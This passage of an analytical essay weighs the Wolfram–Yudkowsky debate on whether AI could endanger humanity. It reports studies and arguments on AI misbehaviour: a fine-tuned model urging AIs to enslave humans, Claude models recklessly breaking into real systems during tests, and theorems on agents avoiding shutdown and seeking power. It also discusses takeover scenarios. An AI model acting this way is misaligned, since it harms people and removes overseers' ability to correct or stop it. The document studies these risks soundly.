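4. Compare its predictions with those of a coin toss.

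In symbols, where *d* is the choice the system makes and *n* the number of options,

MEG = the average of [ln(probability the best model gave to *d*) − ln(1/*n*)],

and the system's decisions each add such a term if it makes several. The best model of this mouse also runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that runs at random gets 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, since its behaviour is just as systematic. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign to such cases.

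They also tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a goal in the far corner. As they replaced more of an agent's moves with random ones, its MEG fell towards zero. Enlarging the goal area, which made it easier to reach, also lowered the MEG of a perfect agent, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

The score stayed high when the program searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares. A goal inferred from behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one the designers set.

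A stream's MEG depends heavily on the chosen outcome. Suppose a stream meets many forks and always takes the steeper channel. If the outcome is "ends up in the steeper channel", the stream gets the maximum MEG, like the perfect mouse. Now suppose the outcome is "reaches the sea", and the steeper channel leads there half the time and into a closed basin the other half. Assuming that the stream is aiming for the sea then predicts its choices no better than a coin toss, so its MEG is zero. This agrees with James, since the water follows a path that only sometimes leads to the supposed end.

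MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the same feature limits the measure. If the chosen outcome is the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because one can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it did. This is the same as Wolfram's objection, and it means that calculating a language model's MEG with respect to the text it writes would be of little use. They propose looking only at effects outside the system. They also mention penalizing complicated goals, which is close to Yudkowsky's message length. A related problem arises with a system that takes instructions, because the measure fully captures its goal-directedness only if the chosen variables include the instruction.

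Other limits are more practical. Calculating MEG requires trying out different behaviours in the system's environment, which may take too much computing if the environment is large. The score describes behaviour in the situations tested and can change in new ones. A strongly goal-directed system may also score low if the observer doesn't think to measure the outcome it pursues.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the distant one. Someone worried about what an AI is after next year could therefore look for evidence in what it steers towards tomorrow. But the two aims may look identical, so behaviour alone may not reveal which one the system would drop if it could not pursue both.

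People can still read a goal into a system under either measure, but using both makes their claim easier to check. They must name the outcome before looking, account for how long a description the goal needs, and then predict something new. Almost anyone could do this for a chess program, but nobody could do it for the coin.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

People can ask a language model what it prefers, which they can't do with a stream. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which one each model preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first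 one.

They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the chance is about 84 per cent.

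Larger models' preferences fitted such a scale better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Independent coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. The scale also partly predicted answers to open-ended questions. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

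Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Later work supports the finding of consistency but casts doubt on the conclusion. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to five models, which had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across more than 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the models' choices far more than rewording the question did.

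In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts, and found significant differences in 37 per cent of these 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smallest model changed least, in 15. In another experiment with 50 outcomes, the categories stayed in broadly the same order, but the median shift in exchange rates, such as ten lives for one, was a factor of 2.47. A figure like GPT-4o's therefore describes a model in one setting and may not apply in another.

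A model's preferences could also be consistent without affecting what it does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, though not the most advanced ones. They fitted a preference scale to each model's choices, and it predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low on that model's scale. Three other language models compared the texts written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without seeing the promised reward.

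Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high | Reward the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Reward that funds something harmful | No reward | 40.5% |

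Offering the models a reward they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their writing, even when the reward was saving 1,000 lives. An appeal for effort did raise the quality, so the models could write better. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so this result may reflect a habit of refusing rather than a desire to prevent harm. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, and a person wouldn't work harder for a prize they didn't believe in either.

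Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the donation advice the models gave and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. The evidence so far suggests that language models have fairly orderly preferences when asked, but that details of these preferences change with the setting and only weakly predict how hard a model will work. The models steer much more reliably towards whatever the prompt asks for than towards these preferences.

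### Does the danger require felt desire?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on a system that chooses actions by their expected results, finds other actions when the first ones fail, and works toward an outcome that people would hate. The system doesn't have to feel anything to do this, just as a homing torpedo can sink a ship without feeling anything. Whether a machine has experiences matters for how people should treat it and whether its existence has any value, but not for whether it can kill them.

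One can avoid the dispute over words in the same way as the one over alien physics. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* suggests asking whether people would like what a system steers the world towards. If Wolfram dislikes the word "want", he can instead predict which obstacles the system will get round, without weakening the argument about danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word "wantlike" even to amoebas and thermostats, but the argument depends on much more steering than that. To cause human extinction, an AI would have to pursue one goal through a long series of different tasks and settings, despite people trying to stop it. Today's agents get around many obstacles within a task, but the preference studies provide much weaker evidence that a model carries a goal of its own from one task to another.

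Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences which look misaligned in a questionnaire are not necessarily a safety concern. This is fair for the preferences they tested, but we can conclude little from it about the goals an agent adopts when someone gives it a job. Instructions strongly influenced the models, so an agent could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen instruction too hard, even without any lasting preference of its own. Changeable preferences are not very reassuring either, because, as Trhlik and colleagues point out, a safety test in one setting gives limited assurance about another.

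Wolfram's worry about anthropomorphism does apply to the other traits people assume when they say that a machine wants something. A person who wants one thing usually also wants to stay alive, dislikes interference and cares about the same things next week. A machine could steer well towards an outcome without having any of these traits. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable machine to protect itself anyway, because of instrumental convergence rather than any felt wish to survive. It could not reach its goal if somebody switched it off.

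## Where would unwanted goals come from, and would most of them endanger people?

Instrumental convergence applies only to an AI that already has a goal. Wolfram asked how a machine would come by a goal that nobody gave it, and why that goal would be deadly rather than merely odd. He and Yudkowsky discussed these questions later in the conversation, where, according to New Savanna, they finally managed "to find one another".

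### Hitting the target by odd means

Three months before the conversation, Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* studied machine learning in systems small enough that he could draw everything they do. He replaced the neural network with what he calls a rule array, which works like a cellular automaton except that each cell can follow a different rule at each step. The pattern of rules serves the same purpose as the weights in a network.

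One of his arrays mixes two elementary rules. Under Rule 4, a black cell with two white neighbours stays black, and every other cell turns white. Under Rule 146, a white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black, a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are black, and every other cell turns white. The task is to make a pattern that starts from one black cell survive for exactly 50 steps. Training goes as follows:

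1. Pick a place in the array at random and switch its rule.
2. Run the array and count how many steps the pattern survives.
3. Undo the switch if it took the lifetime further from 50.
4. Repeat until the lifetime is 50.

An engineer could solve this with one exception in an otherwise uniform array. If every cell follows Rule 4, the black cell stays in place forever. Placing a single Rule 146 in its path at the step where it should die removes it, because a lone black cell turns white under Rule 146 and its neighbours, which still follow Rule 4, stay white. Random switching normally doesn't produce this solution. It produces complicated patterns that happen to die out on time, and these differ from run to run.

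Wolfram concludes that training samples from the abundant complicated behaviour that simple programs produce and keeps whatever fits the target, rather than building mechanisms. He thinks this works because of computational irreducibility, which makes the behaviour varied enough to contain a solution and random enough that the search seldom gets stuck.

Wolfram also trained an array to compute a function. The position of a single black cell in the top row stands for the input, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row gives the answer. After 50,000 attempted changes, the answers were close to right. He then tried every possible top row, including rows with several black cells, which the training had never covered. The most common result was a blank row, followed by the two values that the function can take, and then a row that showed both values at once. Small changes to the top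 row sometimes altered the answer, and he found no simple description of which ones did. He thinks that noisy training examples would probably make such an array much more robust.

This is a small example of the problem that *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* credited him with raising, that accidental quirks of a trained system can cause trouble later. Training settles what the array does with the inputs it was trained on, but the result for any other input depends on whatever rules training happened to leave behind.

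The models may exaggerate how tangled real networks are. Wolfram mostly trained his arrays by random changes, while engineers train networks by following the slope of the error. When he instead started from a uniform array and made the single most helpful change at each step, he got a slow but orderly solution to the survival task. But the same method soon got stuck on the function, so it isn't clear which result applies better to large networks.

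### Inner and outer optimisers

A system can produce a result by an odd method without having an odd goal. If someone flipped a cell halfway through the 50-step pattern, nothing in the array would steer the pattern back towards a lifetime of 50. By William James's test, the array is like the iron filings rather than Romeo. Yudkowsky's fear requires a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an end.

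His argument involves two searches. The training procedure, the outer optimiser, searches for weights that give a low error. A network that has to cope with many different situations may do best if it also searches through possible moves or plans each time it runs, which makes it an inner optimiser. Training rewards the network for good results on the training examples, whatever inner goal produces them. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they give the same error, and nothing in the basic procedure favours the one the engineers intended.

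Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training can produce an agent that competently pursues something nobody intended. They trained an agent in a simple video game to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer. The experiment doesn't show that the agent searched through plans internally.

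Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It produced people who want food, sex, friendship and status, but few who want to maximise copies of their genes. Among early humans, those desires usually led to surviving children. With contraception and cheap sugar they often don't, and people have mostly kept pursuing them anyway. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky concludes that even an exact and simple outer criterion need not produce a matching inner goal.

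Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) makes the main objection to the comparison with evolution. Selection acts on genes, which only set up a brain that then learns for decades, and it cannot correct what that brain has learnt. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network itself in response to what the network does. On this view, a person learning within one lifetime is a better comparison, and people often come to care about what their upbringing rewarded. Developers can also examine a model and train it again, whereas selection did not adapt people to contraception in advance and has had little time to do so since.

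The objection is a good one against using evolution to predict how far an AI's goals will stray. It is weaker against the claim that they can stray, because gradient descent also corrects only what shows up in training. It is also an awkward objection for Wolfram to make, since he wrote in his essay that machine learning and biological evolution are "remarkably aligned". But he reached that view by training arrays through random mutation, which is much closer to natural selection than gradient descent is.

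Goals might also change after training. One commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* thinks this possibility, more than ordinary programming mistakes, explains Yudkowsky's pessimism. An AI that learns more, thinks for longer or modifies itself may enter situations its makers never considered. If its design is slightly faulty, it could then start to pursue a different goal, even if it had behaved well until then.

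### Evidence from language models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues report coming across an unwanted change of this broad kind. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

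In a second version of the training, the code had the same flaws but the users asked for them, for instance to teach a class on computer security. That model behaved normally. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The answers also had to look like the work of someone willing to harm the user.

Carelessness alone would explain sloppy code, but not a recommendation to enslave people. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training a model for one thing can shift what it appears to value in general. It gives much less support to the idea that the model has a stable inner goal, because four out of five answers to the selected questions were not hostile, and answering a question about ruling the world is not an attempt to do it.

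*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

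Here the goal came from the testers, who had asked the models to break into systems. None of the four cases needs a secret aim to explain it, and recklessness is a better description. That is only partly reassuring, because the models still broke into real systems.

### A space full of mollusc shells

Wolfram asked how bad a typical goal would be if an advanced AI ended up with one that nobody intended. His comparison with mollusc shells goes back to *A New Kind of Science*, where he argued that real shells take nearly every form that a simple model of shell growth can generate. He argued that most of these forms are neither especially good nor especially bad for the animal, and that each finds some place in nature. According to Tenobrus's live notes, he made a similar point while Yudkowsky was explaining paperclip maximisers, imaginary AIs that want only to make as many paperclips as possible.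 Wolfram's point was that if computation is left to run, most of the results will be things people don't care about.

That may well be true of the goals themselves. A machine that wants to calculate digits of π or arrange pebbles in spirals has a goal that doesn't involve people. But pursuing such a goal can still harm them, just as engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the beetles in it. In a well-known line, Yudkowsky says of such an AI that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

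Molluscs also differ from powerful AIs in ways that favour Wolfram's intuition. No mollusc can remake the sea floor to suit its shape, and thousands of species hold each other in check. His picture fits a world of many modest systems better than one in which a single system is far ahead. Even among many modest systems, one AI with a lethal goal could be enough to endanger people if the others failed to restrain it.

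Yudkowsky expects much worse odds because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. In the standard version, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012 and developed in 2014, these means include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In the comments under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, the listener couldn't see why an AI asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell should threaten the planet. A commenter answered that the job would take decades of work on new technology and that a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin it, so taking over the world might be the safest plan. The listener objected that disabling the weapons would be easier. The commenter replied that governments would rebuild them, and that anything able to prevent this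 for decades would already have the power to take over.

The reply works only for an AI that insists on near-certainty. An AI content with a 90 per cent chance of a strawberry would have no reason to guard every uranium mine on Earth. The listener noticed this gap. He accepted that anything "going hard enough" would gather resources, but did not know what would make most useful systems pursue their goals that hard.

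### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal agent chooses the moves that earn the most reward. The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only where it ends up matters.

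The theorem compares two sets of final situations that the agent could reach. Suppose that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that neither set shares states with the agent's other worthwhile options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of distributing its values among the states make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also contains a worthwhile option with no counterpart in the smaller one, then for some reward functions the larger set is optimal under strictly more of these arrangements.

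Three outcomes are enough to show how this works. At a fork, an agent can go left and be switched off for good (Off), or go right and then settle permanently in state A or state B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, which can fall in six ways:

| Off | A | B | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

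The agent should go right in four of the six cases. Swapping the rewards of Off and A turns each row in which Off is best into one in which A is best, and B is best in two more rows. With 99 permanent alternatives to Off instead of two, avoiding Off would be best in 99 per cent of arrangements. No arrangement includes a reward for survival itself, and staying on is best more often only because it leads to more of the possible rewards.

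Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a state, across a range of reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in Off can expect ½. An agent that can still choose between A and B can expect ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Going right therefore counts as seeking power. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach. For most reward functions, avoiding the ghost is optimal, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

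Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. Several limits stand between the theorem and that forecast:

- It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers choose rewards on purpose. In the example, an engineer who wanted the machine to accept being switched off would try to put the 3 on Off. Turner and colleagues grant this, though they suspect that it is hard to find rewards without bad incentives.
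- Patience matters. If rewards fall at random, an agent that cares only about the next moment is as likely to go left as right, because it doesn't look past the first state on either side.
- The states must match up exactly for the swaps to work, and real environments are seldom so regular.
- Having more options is different from taking them away from people. Turner and colleagues had no formal account of when power-seeking agents disempower others. By a related result, their agents tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

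They also assumed perfectly optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes that assumption by extending the result to many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. But the result still relies on counting settings, so it doesn't show which one training will produce.

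### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks how much we can predict about a superintelligent agent from its rationality alone. He assigns each possible outcome a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent, without favouring any outcome. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected satisfaction. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to pick either, even if one would bring enormous resources.

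With more acts or several stages, some kinds of choice become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three such biases. One favours acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result gets the full value of that result, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible results averages over them, so it usually lands near the middle and is seldom the best of three or more. If the numbers follow a bell curve of the same width for every outcome, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to

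√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and 0.1 for a hundred. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent picks them 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

A second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, which is consistent with the two-to-one result for Off, A and B. The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly end up with *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose between two of the three possible outcomes. If the numbers for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

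Survival, technology and resources are not on Gallow's list. He uses Russian roulette to show that preferring to have more choices later is different from preferring to survive. An agent can stop and stay alive, or play a round with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things equal, random desires favour playing, because far more of the possible plans begin with playing than with stopping. So an agent that prefers to keep its options open may still take a serious risk of dying.

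Gallow also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help him reach his own ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Likewise, an agent that most wants digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer the Earth. He thinks Turner and colleagues leave out such preferences by treating outcomes as if they contained no record of how the agent reached them.

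*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point. Even if an AI would find power very useful for many of its goals, one must also show that it would be willing to disempower humanity to get it, and an agent with several goals may not sacrifice all the others to one. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step. Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that certain means "promote" a goal, so it needs an account of what that means. The paper finds that neither of two existing accounts, one based on raising probabilities and one on fit, makes the convergence dangerous.

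Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, according to its authors' 2025 forum post, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it still has. That seems correct about an agent whose goals drift. But in Gallow's example the agent decides in advance whether to allow a change, and it judges the results by its present desires, so the timing problem does little to undermine his result.

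One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and that nobody can know this without knowing its desires. That is true of dislike for the work, but the time needed and the chance of failure fall as ability rises, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because one often can't say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents Yudkowsky has in mind.

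Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires and *n* available acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1) of choosing any particular one. If exterminating humanity were one of three options, it would have at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. With ten options the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent, and a real agent has far more than ten. Gallow's results don't support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default, but they don't show that the risk is negligible either.

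Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are random only for the sake of argument. He suspects that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some goal picked from all possible goals. If he is right, the proportion of possible goals that are lethal, which Wolfram and Yudkowsky argued about, matters less than the goals that training on human text and human ratings tends to produce. Those goals might include some regard for people, which randomly chosen goals almost never would. They might equally resemble the flawed-code model's goals, or include a regard for people that the AI abandons under pressure to finish a job.

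### The missing calculation

According to Tenobrus's notes, when Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky for an exact scenario, he declined to name the model that would cause extinction. He had a fair reason not to give a date or a sequence of moves, since he could expect Kasparov to win a chess game without being able to predict his moves. He and Soares do tell one detailed story in their 2025 book, as an illustration and not a forecast. But a scenario can be useful even if it doesn't predict what will happen, because it shows that at least one route exists and lets a doubter point to where it would fail.

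Wolfram's closing request for a firmer back-of-envelope calculation exasperated the listener behind *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, who thought Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to firm up exactly those intuitions. Yet an intuition and a calculation are different things, and nobody's notes record the second. It would need a probability for each of the following, given that the earlier ones have happened:

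1. **Developers build superintelligence.** Recent results in mathematics are good evidence of fast progress, but no system yet exceeds the best people at nearly every task.
2. **It pursues something its makers did not intend, or an assigned task without regard to harm.** Both have happened on a small scale, in the coin game and in Anthropic's incidents. Evidence for a lasting goal that a model carries from task to task is weak.
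3. **It pursues this hard enough to make disempowering humanity worthwhile.** The theorems show a tendency to keep options open, under idealised conditions. Whether trained systems would go this far is largely a matter of argument.
4. **People fail to notice or stop it in time.** Monitors catch some misbehaviour and miss some, and nobody has tested them against a system much more capable than their designers.
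5. **It wins.** AI systems can already break into computers, but evidence about a contest that also involves factories, armies and governments does not exist.
6. **Everyone dies.** An AI could take control and leave people alive, if killing them served no purpose or if it cared about them a little. The evidence here is thinnest of all.

If each probability were 90 per cent, the product would be 53 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be under 2 per cent. Yudkowsky distrusts such products and calls the usual mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many stages tend to set each probability too low, because they forget how much the earlier stages would have changed the world, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome. The warning is sound, since a system able to evade its makers, for example, is also more likely to win. But it is a reason to estimate the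 stages carefully rather than skip them.

Much of the disagreement would be over the third number. Wolfram's example of mollusc shells suggests a low one, since most goals would find some harmless place in the world, while Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence puts it close to 100 per cent. An experiment could provide direct evidence by giving capable agents tasks in which seizing extra control would help a little and harm other people a lot, and measuring how often they seize it as they become more capable.

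## Can science say that replacing humanity would be bad?

A reliable estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone would not settle whether that would be bad. Wolfram raised this question between 0:20 and 0:54, when he and Yudkowsky discussed whether machines might succeed humanity as one species succeeds another. They returned to it at 1:11, when they compared truth in ethics with truth in mathematics.

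### What Wolfram said, and what he had said before

One early account makes Wolfram sound callous. Its writer, who had not listened to the recording, summarized Tenobrus's live notes and wondered whether Wolfram was arguing that people's preferences are invalid and that extinction is good because computation is what matters.

The transcript, as *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* quotes it, is milder. Yudkowsky says the universe "gets a little darker" whenever somebody dies, even though the atoms continue as before. Wolfram agrees "viscerally" but has trouble with this as a scientific statement. He calls it a spiritual kind of statement, which he says is "not necessarily bad", and says it treats certain human attributes as sacred. A brain scan could show which region lights up when someone makes an ethical claim, but he doesn't think that would be very useful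 to know. He sees no abstract way to settle what ought to happen, and can imagine people saying that the planet matters more than the humans on it.

Wolfram doesn't mention computation in any of these remarks. That part of the argument comes from his earlier work, especially *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), which he gave at New York University. In that talk, he said that no bright line separates intelligence from mere computation, and that the weather "really does have a mind of its own". In an interview with Voices in AI, he accepted that this might make him a kind of animist, someone who believes there are spirits in everything.

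In the 2016 talk, Wolfram also imagined human civilisation ending up as a box of a trillion uploaded souls, who might seem to an observer from our time to spend eternity playing video games. Whatever they did, he argued, would be computationally equivalent to plain physics or to Rule 30. He found this "a bit of a letdown" and concluded that nobody can define an ultimate purpose or ethics.

### The missing premise

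Someone who wanted to get from these remarks to indifference about extinction could argue as follows:

1. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence, brains, AIs and storms all carry out equally sophisticated computations.
2. So computational sophistication does not set humans apart.
3. Science has no other way to rank a world with people above a world without them.
4. Therefore it would not be bad if people disappeared.

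The argument goes from three lines that describe the world to a last line that evaluates it. The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" in this way without explaining the step. The argument needs a further premise, such as "nothing is bad unless science ranks it as bad" or "only computational sophistication has value". No experiment supports either premise, and both are opinions about value, as Yudkowsky's is.

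The premise about sophistication would also imply too much. A hospital fire is presumably as sophisticated a computation as the patients, so by that standard it would destroy nothing of value. The premise also gives no reason to welcome machine successors, since they would be worth no more than Rule 30. Things that are equally sophisticated can still differ in other ways. For example, one of two identical laptops might be running an air traffic control system and the other a screen saver. A commenter under the 2016 talk replied to Wolfram that everything is equivalent to plain physics, but very few things are equivalent to life.

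In the talk, Wolfram said that there is no abstract way to choose between possible goals, but that people can choose because they have a particular biology and history. He wanted a constitution for AIs to reflect those details, which is nearly the opposite of calling human preferences invalid.

### Which claim did he defend?

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that science does not rank outcomes, that human extinction would therefore not be bad, and that people can set values aside while they work out whether extinction will happen.

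Wolfram clearly defended the claim that science does not rank outcomes. In the passages that *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* quotes from the first hour, he does not defend the claim that extinction would not be bad, and his visceral agreement with Yudkowsky suggests he does not believe it. According to the post, he implicitly assumes that only theories without mental terms can be objectively true.

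Listeners urged setting values aside more than Wolfram did. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, when Yudkowsky said something like "AI will do bad things", Wolfram would ask what "bad" is. The listener who wrote it thought a legitimate reply would have been that we don't want to die, so we should find out whether we will. A commenter under *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* made a similar argument about policy, that governments learn people's preferences from votes and surveys, then look for ways to satisfy them, without having to solve ethics first. Wolfram came close to this approach later in the debate when he asked whether an arbitrary goal would be lethal on average, since one doesn't need a theory of value to check whether something kills people.

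Setting values aside works well for extinction but less well for existential risk as a whole, which includes a drastic loss of humanity's future. Deciding what counts as a drastic loss requires a view about what is worth having. A participant in *Discussion Thread*, part of a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a similar problem with a proposal to let an AI's moral value decide whether its takeover counts as extinction. The participant objected that people who don't believe in moral facts might then disagree forever about what extinction is. It would also be unclear how to classify a world in which one small component of the AI had a little moral value. It seems better to count any world without humans as human extinction, whatever replaces them, and to argue separately about how bad it is.

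The two men also disagreed about what a value judgement rests on. Wolfram quoted the line "We hold these truths to be self-evident", and Yudkowsky answered that the truths don't need to be self-evident. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories* partly disagrees with both men. It argues that moral axioms do have to be self-evident, at least to the people who use them, but that people can still reason soundly about minds. They predict each other by asking "What would I do?", and they often agree on the answer. There is also a fact about what each person prefers, even if it is not a physical fact.

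That last point is right, and the policy argument needs little more. A survey can establish that people want to live and want their children to live, though not that they are right to want this. A government that wants to act on their wishes doesn't have to settle that question first.

### Would anyone be there?

Yudkowsky values conscious minds that care about one another, rather than human bodies as such. Any consolation he would take from machine successors therefore depends partly on whether they would be conscious.

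Wolfram granted that supposing other people are conscious is reasonable scientific induction, and he wanted to know how far the induction extends. He said he was "big on immortality" and found it "kind of shocking" that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, hasn't worked yet. He mentioned a practical problem with it, cooling water without letting it expand. About digital immortality, he instead asked how Yudkowsky would feel. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms* infers from this difference that Wolfram trusts conclusions about consciousness only where something physical continues from the old self to the new one. This is a guess, since he may have been more curious about Yudkowsky's ethics than about engineering.

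Wolfram's *Observer Theory* (2023) addresses the same problem in general terms. It defines an observer as a part of the world that reduces a vast number of external states to a few internal ones and has rich inner activity of its own. Someone looking at a pond or a machine from outside cannot tell for certain whether it contains an observer and can only extrapolate, as people do with each other.

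If so, people should be very slow to hand the world over to successors. They could be wrong about whether those successors have any experience, and nobody could correct the mistake once humanity was gone.

In the essay, Wolfram also makes a distinction that was missing from his ethics talk. He expects the computations inside and outside an observer to be equally sophisticated, but he doesn't think every patch of regularity is usefully called an observer. Someone who cares about minds but not storms is therefore relying on a distinction found in Wolfram's own theory.

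### A mind with another physics

From 1:21 to 1:28, in a part that Machine Learning Street Talk titles "AI Perception and Physical Laws", Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would find itself in the same world as people. Their preceding discussion of quantum mechanics had been leading up to this question. In the listener's paraphrase, Yudkowsky said something like "the universe runs on quarks" whatever anyone thinks the laws of physics are, and Wolfram replied that quarks have different masses at different energy scales.

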